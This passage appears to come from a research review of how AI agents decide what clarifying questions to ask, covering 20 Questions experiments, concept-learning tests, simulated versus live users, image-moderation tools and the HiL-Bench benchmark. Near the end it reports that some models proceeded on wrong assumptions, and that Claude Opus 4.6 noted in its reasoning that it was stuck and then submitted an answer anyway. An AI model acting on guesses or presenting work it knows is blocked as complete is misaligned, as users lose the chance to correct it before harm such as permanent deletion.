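Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions, in which a player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target. One language model asked the questions, and a separate one, which knew the target but saw none of the earlier conversation, answered them. Each of the three categories had 100 targets. With GPT-4o asking, the success rates were as follows.

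| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Choose the most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| **BED-LLM** | **93%** | **86%** | **64%** |
| BED-LLM, but scoring only uncertainty about the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
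| BED-LLM, but measuring uncertainty over hypotheses directly | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| BED-LLM, but without the check against past answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The standard errors are as large as five points, so BED-LLM's lead over the answer-uncertainty version is slight for animals but clear for celebrities. Removing the check against past answers hurt results most for animals and things. In both categories, a careful calculation over incoherent hypotheses gave worse results than no calculation. Across six models and all three categories, BED-LLM beat a plain request for a good question by 37.4 percentage points on average.

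Choudhury and colleagues' second test was about taste in films, which is closer to the inbox problem than a guessing game is because it has no single right answer. They wrote 200 one-paragraph profiles of people's tastes. The agent could ask five multiple-choice questions, which another model answered from the profile. The agent then recommended ten films, and the answering model rated each from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations were rated higher than those from a plain request, but the gap was narrower than in the game, mostly because the plain request did better here. The version that scored only uncertainty about the answer had no advantage over a plain request. BED-LLM's benefit was clearest when the questioner and the answerer were different kinds of model. This is encouraging because real users are not copies of the agent, and a questioner paired with a copy of itself can predict the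 answers unusually well.

Kobalczyk and colleagues had similar results with a simpler method. In a ten-round game with 15 target animals, the agent listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, wrote five candidate questions and asked the one that split the list most evenly. The right animal ranked higher among its guesses than when the model wrote a question unaided or picked the best of its own five.

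In the second experiment, which involved computer code, the agent could ask whether a test case was correct or what the function should output for a certain input. A reference program supplied the answers. The agent could also run each candidate program, so it could tell almost without error which ones fitted the answers. After four questions, choosing questions by calculation led to more correct programs than choosing them unaided, and questions about outputs generally helped more than yes-or-no questions. An inbox agent cannot run anything to determine whether "anything that advertises something" covers the hospice's raffle.

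In both experiments the calculation helped weaker models more. GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4o-mini in the game, and the less capable models also gained more on code. Later tests of BED-LLM have been less favourable. When Hartmann and colleagues reimplemented it on Qwen2.5 models, the 14-billion-parameter model was worse at guessing animals with it than without it. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, tested it on a small Gemma model. It did only modestly better than the model with reasoning switched on, and in some categories it did worse than the model with reasoning switched off. One explanation is that a weak model predicts answers badly, which makes the calculation inaccurate. The strongest models may have little left to gain. None of these experiments used a current frontier model as the questioner, so the size of the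 advantage today is unknown.

### Training a model to skip the calculation

The full loop is slow. In Kriz and colleagues' test, BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds per game, or about two minutes per question if a game uses all 20 questions. Few users would wait that long for each question. The alternative, known as amortisation, is to do the calculation during training and reward the model for questions that score well. The trained model can then produce a good question directly.

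Hartmann and colleagues trained language models to play 20 Questions with two rewards, for information gain and for naming the target in few turns. A model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its success rate, while one with 14 billion gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

The reward in that method comes from the trained model's own hypotheses and predictions, so a model with a poor picture of the possibilities learns from that poor picture. Kriz and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 200 animals as the hypotheses and had a larger model, GPT-5, predict the answers. They also rewarded the small model's written reasoning along with its question. Their model solved more games than BED-LLM or Hartmann and colleagues' method in most categories, including some it had not trained on, and took about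 39 seconds per game. Training that looked two questions ahead also helped in a task where the first question gives no information by itself but makes the second one useful. Boutilier had identified such situations as the weakness of judging one question at a time.

A fixed list can also be too narrow. Kriz and colleagues trained one version on 100 mammals and then asked it to guess animals in general. Because the list contained only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward during training. On animals that weren't mammals, this version did worse than the model did before this training. It was also worse on mammals than a version trained on a mixture of 100 animals. By analogy, a designer who assumed that everyone keeps receipts would train an inbox agent not to ask about them, and the agent would fail users who don't keep them.

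Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small model to imitate a conventional program that tracks its beliefs with explicit probabilities. In their film task, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight attributes and answers ten comparisons between pairs of films. The model then recommends one of 40 other films. Before training, its recommendations were no better than chance. After training, the recommended film's average rank was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (the user's favourite) to 1, close to the program's 0.07. When the model learned to copy only the program's questions, it gathered the information but failed to turn it into a good recommendation. It did much better when it also learned to write down its current estimate of the user's weights at each turn. Written estimates would also be useful for inbox tasks, since the user can correct them.

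It is less clear whether such skills carry over to new tasks. Li, Chang and Garcia found little transfer among their three tasks: choosing films, decoding hidden circuits and guessing words. Hartmann and colleagues tried their models on simulated medical interviews, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and barely changed for the larger one. Kriz and colleagues trained on guessing games about diseases and tested on medical interviews, where correct diagnoses rose from 86 to 90 out of 95 in dermatology and from 78 to 83 out of 92 in other specialties. Gains this small could be partly luck. None of these researchers trained or tested a model on finding where a user's category ends.

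### When an informative question leaves no good hypotheses

*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) tests category learning. Its categories are sets of whole numbers from 0 to 100, such as the multiples of 4. The learner asks about one number at a time and gets a correct "yes" or "no". Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes hypotheses as short Python programs. The learner keeps the programs that run and agree with every answer so far, and gives more weight to simpler ones and to those that cover fewer numbers.

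The experiment compares three ways of choosing the next number to ask about. The first maximises expected information gain, and the second picks at random. The third, the positive test strategy, picks a number that is in the category according to the leading hypothesis, so the learner expects a "yes". Psychologists have often called this confirmation bias when people do it. The table shows how many questions each method needed, up to a limit of 50.

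| Rule | Random | Positive test | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | none in 50 | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Digits sum to less than 8 | none in 50 | none in 50 | 43 |
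| Remainder 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | none in 50 | 31 |
| One less than a prime | none in 50 | none in 50 | none in 50 |
| Twice a square, minus 2 | none in 50 | none in 50 | none in 50 |

Seeking information was the slowest method on all four easy rules, but the fastest or tied for fastest on every harder rule that any method solved. Positive tests can fail on a rule like "multiples of 3 or 7" because a learner whose leading hypothesis is "multiples of 3" asks about numbers such as 9, 30 and 66 and gets a "yes" each time. It never tries 14, which would show that the category is wider.

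Chari and Pattanaik attribute the results on easy rules to what happens after an informative answer. The most informative question is about a number on which the current hypotheses disagree, so the answer eliminates many of them and the learner has to ask the language model for more. The new hypotheses must fit an awkward set of answers, and the model often responds with programs that don't run or are far too specific. Chari and Pattanaik call this the support-mismatch trap. The calculation of information gain assumes that the right hypothesis is already in the pool and ignores how hard the pool will be to refill.

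Something similar could happen in the inbox if the agent asks about a receipt that is half advertisement and the user calls it promotional. That answer would rule out most of the simple descriptions, and the model may then propose "mail from shoe shops that mentions a delivery date".

The published steps for multiples of 4 suggest a further cause. The information-seeking learner began by favouring "divisible by 4". It asked about 64 and 32, got "yes" both times, and became practically certain that the rule was "powers of 2". Its next two questions, about 22 and 77, couldn't correct this because neither number fits either rule. The mistake only showed at the fifth question, about 36. The extra weight for small categories probably contributed. Seven numbers up to 100 are powers of 2 and 26 are multiples of 4, so under this weighting each "yes" to a number in both sets favours the powers of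 2 by nearly four to one. That weighting is justified when someone else draws examples at random from the category, since two powers of 2 in a row would be unlikely if the rule were multiples of 4, but here the learner chose 64 and 32 itself.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only 12 rules and gives a single figure for each method, with no measure of variation between runs. A run is supposed to end when the learner is at least 95% confident in one hypothesis, but the run on multiples of 4 continued after the learner was nearly certain of a wrong one, so the counts must also depend on some other condition. Random questions also did at least as well as positive tests on all four easy rules. The results are therefore decent evidence that information-seeking questions can backfire, but much weaker evidence that confirmation bias is a rational adaptation.

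For an agent that deletes things, positive tests have an advantage that can't appear in the number game. They check the emails that the agent is about to delete, so they tend to reveal a category that is too wide. They miss a category that is too narrow, but that error only leaves some advertising in the inbox. Chari and Pattanaik suggest starting with safe questions and moving to the boundary when progress stalls, but they didn't test this.

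### Listing every rule, and using hints

A designer can avoid the trap if the possible rules are few enough to list. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do this for rules about sequences of events. An inbox rule of this kind would be "keep a delivery notice until the parcel arrives, then delete it". Their program generates every formula up to a certain length, as many as 5.1 million, and keeps those that fit the answers. It then takes its current hypothesis and a rival and constructs a sequence of events on which the two disagree. It asks the user to accept or reject that sequence, and either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas.

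The program found a correct formula for all 36 target rules in every run when it compared its hypothesis with all rivals. After an initial sample of ten random sequences, it needed about six more labels on average when any sequence was possible, and two or three when a simulated environment limited which sequences could occur. Checking only three rivals at a time was less reliable. When any sequence was possible and the program tried the most similar rivals first, it succeeded in 64 of 100 runs, because many of those rivals were the same rule in different words. It succeeded in all 100 when it tried the most different rivals first.

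The user can also give hints in ordinary language, so the experiment tests label questions combined with rule questions. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The program asks whether something required is missing, and the user replies that a delivery should follow every pickup. That hint is true but incomplete, and it reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

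Roy and Huang compared two ways of using a hint about the general type of rule. The program either uses the hint to decide which rivals to consider first, or searches the formulas that match the hint and looks further only if none fits the labels. The table gives results for the version that compares all rivals.

| Use of the hint | Labels, any sequence | Labels, in an environment | Success when the hint is wrong |
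|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 16.2 | 12.5 | not applicable |
| Decide the order of rivals | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100 of 100 and 80 of 80 runs |
| Restrict the search | 14.6 | 10.5 | 74 of 100 and 43 of 80 runs |

Restricting the search reduces the number of labels needed by 10% to 16% when the hint is right, but often prevents success when it is wrong. That reduction isn't worth the risk for an agent whose user may forget exceptions. If the user says that receipts never count as promotional, the agent should give less weight to hypotheses that conflict with this rule but keep them available, in case a later label contradicts it.

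These figures come from experiments in which a program played the user. It labelled every sequence correctly and gave its hints as formulas, so no language model had to translate a remark such as "it should drop things off first". The learner was also given the length of the correct formula to within one symbol, information that no inbox agent would have.

### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user with a fixed profile can't show criteria drift, because nothing it reads changes the profile. It also doesn't have to form a view of charity newsletters on the spot, as Koriat and Sorka think people do. In 20 Questions, most answers are facts about an animal or a celebrity, and in the experiments with numbers and sequences, the target rule determines them. So the most informative questions, which tend to be about borderline cases, get far more reliable answers in these tests than people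 would probably give.

Language models that simulate people also behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same customer-service agent on 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave complete information early and expressed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would object. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The real gap may be wider, because the people were also playing a part, with written instructions on what to want.

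In the same study, GPT-5.1 as a simulated user also rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. This matters for the film test of BED-LLM, in which the simulated user also scored the recommendations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) collects related findings, including a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people do.

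These problems may also affect comparisons between methods, even when every method is tested on the same cooperative simulated users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), for example, methods for inferring a person's preferred writing style helped with simulated users but not with people. GPT-4o's styles were more extreme and more consistent than real ones, which made them easier to infer, and it revised without tiring. A ranking of question-choosing methods could also fail to hold for people if the top method depends on clear, consistent answers. Calculated information gain could well be such a method, because it uses the model's own forecast of how users will answer.

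The tests also assume that the twentieth question is no more tiring than the first. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for asking questions in their formula, but in their experiments it is the same for every question. Researchers can program a simulated user to lose patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) did this, and some of what an assistant learned from simulated users carried over to people. But people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the programmed impatience had not been designed to capture. The suggested explanation is that people stop once they feel they have told the assistant enough, and keep going while something important remains unsaid.

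## Studies with live users: what questioning gains and how hard it feels

Experiments with people avoid the problems of simulated users, but they are slower and more expensive, so few exist and most are small. In the largest, Li and colleagues gave 388 people five minutes each to explain to GPT-4 what they wanted, then measured how well it predicted their decisions. The study first appeared online in October 2023, so the model that asked the questions is several generations old.

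### Five minutes with GPT-4

Each participant had one of three tasks:

- **Articles:** choosing which of 16 online articles they would like to read.
- **Stealing bread:** deciding in which of 28 situations it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- **Email addresses:** deciding which of 54 strings of characters look like valid email addresses.

None of these involves sorting mail, but the third comes closest to the inbox problem because it asks people to apply a familiar category to odd cases that most of them have never considered.

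Each participant also used only one method. GPT-4 asked some people to judge edge cases it had invented, and asked others either yes-or-no questions or open questions. Another group wrote a description of their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, which the system picked either at random or for variety. Each combination of task and method had 19 to 31 people.

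Everyone then judged the test cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to say "yes" to each case. Li and colleagues scored these estimates by p(correct), the probability GPT-4 had given to the answer the person chose. If GPT-4 put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 for a person who said "yes" and 0.2 for one who said "no". The researchers chose this score over a count of correct predictions because GPT-4 tended to give the same verdict on every test case in pilot tests.

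They also wanted to reward speed, so they calculated p(correct) after each minute of conversation, subtracted GPT-4's score before it had any information about the person, and took the area under the resulting curve. Suppose two methods both raise p(correct) from 0.50 to 0.60 over five minutes, but one reaches 0.60 in the first minute and stays there while the other gains 0.02 a minute. Adding up the gains at the end of each minute gives the first method 0.50 and the second 0.30.

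By this measure, open questions significantly outperformed every alternative to questioning in the article task. They also beat written descriptions in the task about email addresses and did about as well as them in the one about stealing bread. For email addresses, however, only the invented edge cases led to significantly better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information about the person. Written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than having no information, so open questions could beat them without significantly improving on that baseline. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

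A likely reason for the difference between tasks is that a remark such as "I follow science but not finance" covers many articles at once. Most people have no general view about which punctuation marks an email address may contain, but they can judge a specific example.

The advantage of questioning looks smaller when the same conversations are scored in other ways. After the full five minutes, the questioning methods were generally still ahead, but often not significantly, so part of their benefit was getting results sooner. Li and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4's probabilities ranked the "yes" cases above the "no" cases. These gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, and varied more. The choice of measure matters for an inbox agent because p(correct) rises whenever a model becomes more confident in an answer it already had right, and that added confidence may not change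 what the agent deletes.

Li and colleagues later had GPT-4o make the predictions from the same conversations. The results held for articles but weakened for email addresses, which they attribute to GPT-4o being more sensitive to noisy answers. In one example, GPT-4 had asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign. The participant said no, then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this, but GPT-4o didn't. If the participant only meant that the full stop was optional, the two answers are consistent and GPT-4o misread the "no" as ruling it out. An agent that asks "Should a promotional email contain a discount?" could likewise misread "no" as ruling out emails with discounts.

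A model can also waste its limited time with a user by staying on one topic. In one conversation with Mixtral, an open-weight model, a participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral kept asking about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read anything about running as preparation for emergencies. Overall, though, Mixtral's questions worked about as well as GPT-4's.

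### Effort and influence

Li and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how mentally demanding they found their method. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no.

The people who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An agent therefore shouldn't take "I think that covers everything" as a reason not to ask.

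Questions might also change the preferences they are supposed to reveal, just as Koriat and Sorka's slanted passages changed people's answers about categories. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers to each test case between people GPT-4 had questioned and people who had only written a description. The shares were similar, so they concluded that questioning had not shifted preferences.

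This rules out little beyond a large shift in one direction. With 30 people in a group, a share near one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Writing about when it is acceptable to steal bread may also change a person's mind, so views in the comparison group may have shifted too.

### Calculated questions with real people

In the first experiment, the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for the most informative question. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether choosing questions by calculation would work better with live users. Several researchers from the first experiment worked on this study, which used a similar article task.

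The system first had GPT-4 list ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model kept an estimate of how much the person cared about each feature. It then chose the comparison between two feature combinations with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 put that comparison into ordinary language with two sample articles. About 40 people used each version for five minutes, then made 15 choices between real New York Times articles.

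When the statistical model made the predictions, comparisons chosen by calculation worked better than those GPT-4 chose on its own. Given the same answers, the statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. This is some evidence that the advantage calculation has in simulations can carry over to people, although it covers only one task and an old model.

Open questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison when GPT-4 made the predictions, presumably because a sentence about someone's interests gives much more information than "Option A". The complete system also outperformed earlier methods. An inbox agent might ask an open question, turn the reply into explicit estimates, and calculate what to ask next.

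Several later systems of this kind went back to simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025) trained a questioner on conversations generated by GPT-4, and acknowledges that real conversations could differ. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, combined language models with a statistical method for choosing questions about investment advice, but tested the system only on simulated investors.

### From labelling images to revising a definition

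In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues at Google (2023) had 14 people each build an image classifier for one concept, such as "gourmet tuna". After each person labeled a first batch of 100 images, the system repeatedly asked for labels on the 100 images it had classified with the least confidence. After 600 labels and about 24 minutes, the classifiers scored 16% higher than a model given only the concept's name. For the harder concepts, they also beat classifiers trained on 3,000 labels from crowd workers who had read the user's instructions.

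Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Collaborator*, used a language model for most of the labelling. It broke the concept into simpler questions ("is the food tuna"), had an image model answer them, and combined the answers to label each image. The user labelled only 100 images, to help choose the best version of the system. Across 14 concepts, the resulting classifiers scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.68 for classifiers trained on the users' labels. Toubal and colleagues describe this as a reduction from 2,000 labels to 100, but their comparison used about 600 user labels per concept, as the original study did.

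Both systems assumed that users already knew what they meant. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, built one for people who are still working it out. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions that moderators had written for their work. Moderators typically split a concept into parts, then looked for borderline images and revised the definition to deal with them. The system supports the same process:

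1. **Split the concept.** A language model proposes parts that the concept might include or exclude. For "healthy food", these include fruit smoothies, raw ingredients and pictures of people cooking. The user looks at sample images and decides whether each part is in, out or irrelevant.
2. **Find borderline images.** The language model writes search queries for doubtful cases, such as salads with a lot of mayonnaise. The system groups the images it finds and picks a group, favouring those where the user's feedback has been most useful but also trying neglected ones. From that group it selects a small batch that raises a single ambiguity, for example whether a creamy sauce makes a healthy dish unhealthy.
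3. **Ask the user.** The user labels each image. Where the user and the classifier disagree, the user adds a short reason, such as "too much cream in this salad".
4. **Revise the definition.** The language model drafts several new definitions, and the system keeps the one that agrees best with all the user's labels so far. The user can edit it before the next batch.

The written definition also serves as the classifier's instructions, so the user can read the standard that the system is applying.

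In the inbox, this method would show the user six order receipts that all have advertising at the bottom. By labeling all six, the user would in effect set a rule for such receipts while seeing the coupons and other possible exceptions.

### Why the system ignores the classifier's confidence

Agile Modeling asked about images to which its classifier gave a probability near 50%. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues avoided this method because their classifier is a general vision-language model following a written definition, and the confidence scores of such models are often unreliable. A model may give a probability near 100% for an image that people find ambiguous, or near 50% for one they find obvious. An inbox agent might assign a 99% probability that an email about a hospice's raffle is promotional when the user would find it hard to decide.

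Their system instead has a language model look for cases that the current wording of the definition leaves open. The model has to imagine these cases, and the professional moderators had found that language models missed many of the difficult ones, because real borderline images are often cropped, blurred or cluttered. The system also mostly asks about cases near the user's category line, where the experiments on categorisation found the least consistent answers. Writing down reasons and comparing similar images may make users more consistent, but the study didn't measure whether they would give the same labels again.

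The fourth step also doesn't account for criteria drift. It gives old and new labels equal weight, so if the user has become stricter about cream since the first round, the early labels make the definition looser than the user now wants.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) measures uncertainty differently, for a tool that filters YouTube comments. The model classifies each comment five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and the tool asks the user about comments that get different verdicts. This avoids relying on a stated probability, but it still selects comments the model is uncertain about, which aren't necessarily the ones the user is unsure of.

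### Nine people and two concepts

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues tested their system, Agile Deliberation, with nine coworkers who had no professional experience of moderation. Each took part in two 90-minute sessions, using Agile Deliberation in one and working manually in the other. In the manual session, they searched for borderline images and edited the definition themselves, and could consult a definition from Modeling Collaborator. They spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 test images.

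The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", a moderation category for images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person used a different concept with each system, because someone who had already worked out what they meant by "healthy food" couldn't start again from a vague idea.

The researchers compared the classifiers' verdicts with each person's labels using three measures. Precision is the share of images the classifier includes that the person would also include. Recall is the share of images the person would include that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

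$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table compares three classifiers for each group. The first used the original short description, the second used an automatic expansion of it by Modeling Collaborator, and the third used the definition the participant produced. The last two columns show the change from the first classifier to the third.

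| Concept and method | F1, short description | F1, automatic expansion | F1, participant's definition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.80 to 0.63 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.84 to 0.68 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.99 to 0.84 |
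| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.92 to 0.79 |

In every row, the participant's definition raised the classifier's precision and lowered its recall. This tradeoff suits deletion. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 emails are promotional, and an agent has the precision and recall in the first row. Working from the short description, it deletes 80 promotional emails and about 149 that the user wanted. With the participant's definition, it deletes 63 promotional emails and about 48 wanted ones. Under the same penalties as before (20 for losing a wanted email, 1 for keeping a promotional one), the total loss falls from about 3,000 to about 1,000. But an agent that deleted nothing would incur a loss of only 100, so even the improved classifier is far from good enough to delete emails unsupervised.

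It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from Agile Deliberation. For "paid to play", F1 rose by 11 points with it and 8 points with manual work. That difference is small, and each group had only a few people. When the researchers gave the finished definitions to two open-weight models, the manual definitions improved more on the short description, by 15 and 12 points, compared with 6 and 10 for those from Agile Deliberation.

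For "healthy food", the Agile Deliberation group started at 0.48 and the manual group at 0.82, which left the manual group much less room to improve. Both groups had the same short description and test images, so the first classifier should have picked roughly the same images for both. The number of images a person counts as healthy equals the number the classifier picks, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. That comes to about 33% of the classifier's picks for the Agile Deliberation group and 79% for the manual group. People in the Agile Deliberation group therefore seem to have counted fewer than half as many images as healthy.

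A few people with strict ideas about food may have ended up in one group by chance. But the participants labelled the test images after their session, so looking at creamy salads for 45 minutes may also have made them stricter. If so, the final score partly reflects how well the definition matches a view the system helped to form, rather than one the person already had. The later view may still be the more considered one.

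Collecting test labels before people use a tool also has a drawback, because using it can change their view of the category. In Promptimizer's laboratory study, participants labelled the test comments first. While refining a filter, one of them realised that several comments in the training data didn't belong in the category and changed their labels. If the test set contained similar comments, a filter that followed this person's new view would be marked wrong on them.

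The researchers also tested Agile Deliberation only as a whole, so they can't say whether the borderline images helped or whether most of the benefit came from having a language model rewrite the definition.

### Lower effort, but compared with what?

Participants rated the effort of reaching a good result at 3.1 on average with Agile Deliberation and 4.7 with manual work. They also reported less stress and annoyance (1.7 compared with 3.0). All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation. Differences in mental demand, frustration and how well people felt they had expressed their ideas also favoured it, but with so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

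The manual method was a lot of work because people had to think of their own searches. They tried 7.3 on average, often variations on one idea, such as healthy food next to fried food. One participant found it hard to think of searches that would contradict their own definition. So the ratings show that responding to borderline cases is easier than finding them, but they don't show that people would rather answer questions than let the system guess.

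Promptimizer provides a comparison closer to that. Sixteen people first labelled 20 comments to create a filter. The system then improved it in two ways, automatically from those labels and with the person choosing which mistakes to fix and explaining why. The final F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.749 and 0.756. All 16 still preferred to take part, though they found it fairly demanding, and they tended to think their involvement had improved the filter. They may have noticed improvements that a test of 100 comments missed, or their own effort may have made the result look better to them. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that questioning has improved the decisions.

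*DimSteer* (2026) is a system that suggests sliders for features of a text's style. In a test with 16 people, the median effort rating was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with written prompts, and people felt about equally successful with both. They said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust but generally wouldn't have thought to ask for. The task was writing, which has no category boundary, but the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that people don't notice what their own descriptions leave out.

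### Labels, rules and open questions compared

Wang and colleagues had 37 people build comment filters and compared three methods: prompting, labelling and keyword rules. Prompting produced F1 scores 0.14 higher than labelling and 0.11 higher than keyword rules, and on average it came within 5% of its best F1 in the first five minutes. But participants found labelling the least demanding and least frustrating. The methods did not differ significantly in accuracy (the share of correct verdicts) or in which one people preferred overall.

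That experiment can't show which kind of input is most informative, because the prompts went to GPT-4 while the labels trained a much simpler classifier. Li and colleagues' experiment is fairer because GPT-4 made every prediction, using whatever the person had provided. Open questions did best for broad interests, and invented edge cases were the only method with a clear benefit for email addresses. But the email task had only about 20 people per method, so the ranking of the three question styles is uncertain.

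The results suggest starting the inbox clean-up with an open question about its purpose, then asking the user to label small batches of similar messages. Labeling is a tedious way to convey something the user already knows. One participant in the filter experiment, who already had a clear preference, asked, "Why am I going through hundreds of these". Similarly, a user who wants to keep all receipts could more easily say so in a sentence.

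Rule questions have the weakest direct support. Li and colleagues' yes-or-no questions often had this form ("Should an email address contain..."). People found them easy to answer, but the dispute over the full stop shows that a bare "no" can convey little. An agent can reduce the problem by saying what it would do with the answer, for example "So I'll keep all 40 of these". None of these studies tested such confirmations separately.

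The time people spent also limits what an inbox agent can copy. In Agile Modeling, users labeled 100 images in just under three minutes. At that pace, labeling 1,000 items would take about 28 minutes, less time than participants in Agile Deliberation spent on a definition. Emails take longer to judge than images, but a 45-minute discussion of what "promotional" means would still save the user little or no time on a single clean-up of 1,000 messages. Such a discussion makes more sense for a standing instruction that will cover years of mail, or for a moderation rule that will apply to millions of images.

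## Tests of agents: whether they ask before acting, and in time

Agile Deliberation and similar tools ask the user questions at points their designers chose in advance. An agent clearing an inbox has to decide for itself when to ask, while it is working and able to delete messages. Researchers test whether an agent does this by taking a task it can complete, removing information it needs, and giving it a way to ask. They then score both the result and the questions.

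Most of these tests leave out a detail, such as a date range or a file's location, and provide a simulated user who has the exact answer. Few give the agent a category whose boundary it has to work out. So for the inbox, the results help show whether an agent notices that it doesn't know enough and stops in time. They show much less about whether it would then find the user's boundary, which could take asking the user to label several examples, including some the user isn't sure about.

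### Gaps that the agent has to notice

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adapts 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks, half on repairing software and half on writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, which may be missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent can send questions to a simulated colleague, which returns the stored answer if a question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

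Some of the gaps are unclear categories. One task is about "overcrowded" schools but doesn't define the word, and another is about "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. But Trinh and colleagues require every gap to have a single, unambiguous resolution, so one good question retrieves the whole definition. This is like assuming that the inbox user could state a complete rule when asked what "promotional" means.

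The benchmark scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which penalises both needless questions and missed ones. Ask-F1 is calculated like the F1 score in the classifier studies, but here precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about.

Suppose the inbox agent should ask about receipts, the charity's newsletter and the dentist's offer. It asks about receipts and the newsletter, but also about the clothes shop's sale and the sister's letter. Its precision is 50%, its recall 67% and its Ask-F1 57%. Asking about everything doesn't help. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. Ask-F1 doesn't account for stakes, so failing to ask about 40 receipts lowers the score no more than failing to ask about a single email from the dentist.

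The table shows results for the database tasks. An agent counts as solving a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds. This would be a generous standard for managing an inbox, where an agent can't undo a permanent deletion and try again.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
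| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask, and none asked about more than 37% of the gaps. The GPT models mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions and rarely asked. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

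The scoring explains part of the collapse. The database tasks have four gaps on average, and an agent fails if it leaves any of them open. If an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each gap, and the chances are independent, it will ask about all four in only about 14% of attempts. In the inbox, by contrast, an agent that settles the receipts and the newsletter but overlooks the dentist has still done most of the job.

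Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved, because the two GPT-5 models' scores are close to their earlier averages across both kinds of task. Opus 4.6 averaged only about 24% in the original paper, so the set-up has probably changed, and models can be compared fairly only within the current list.

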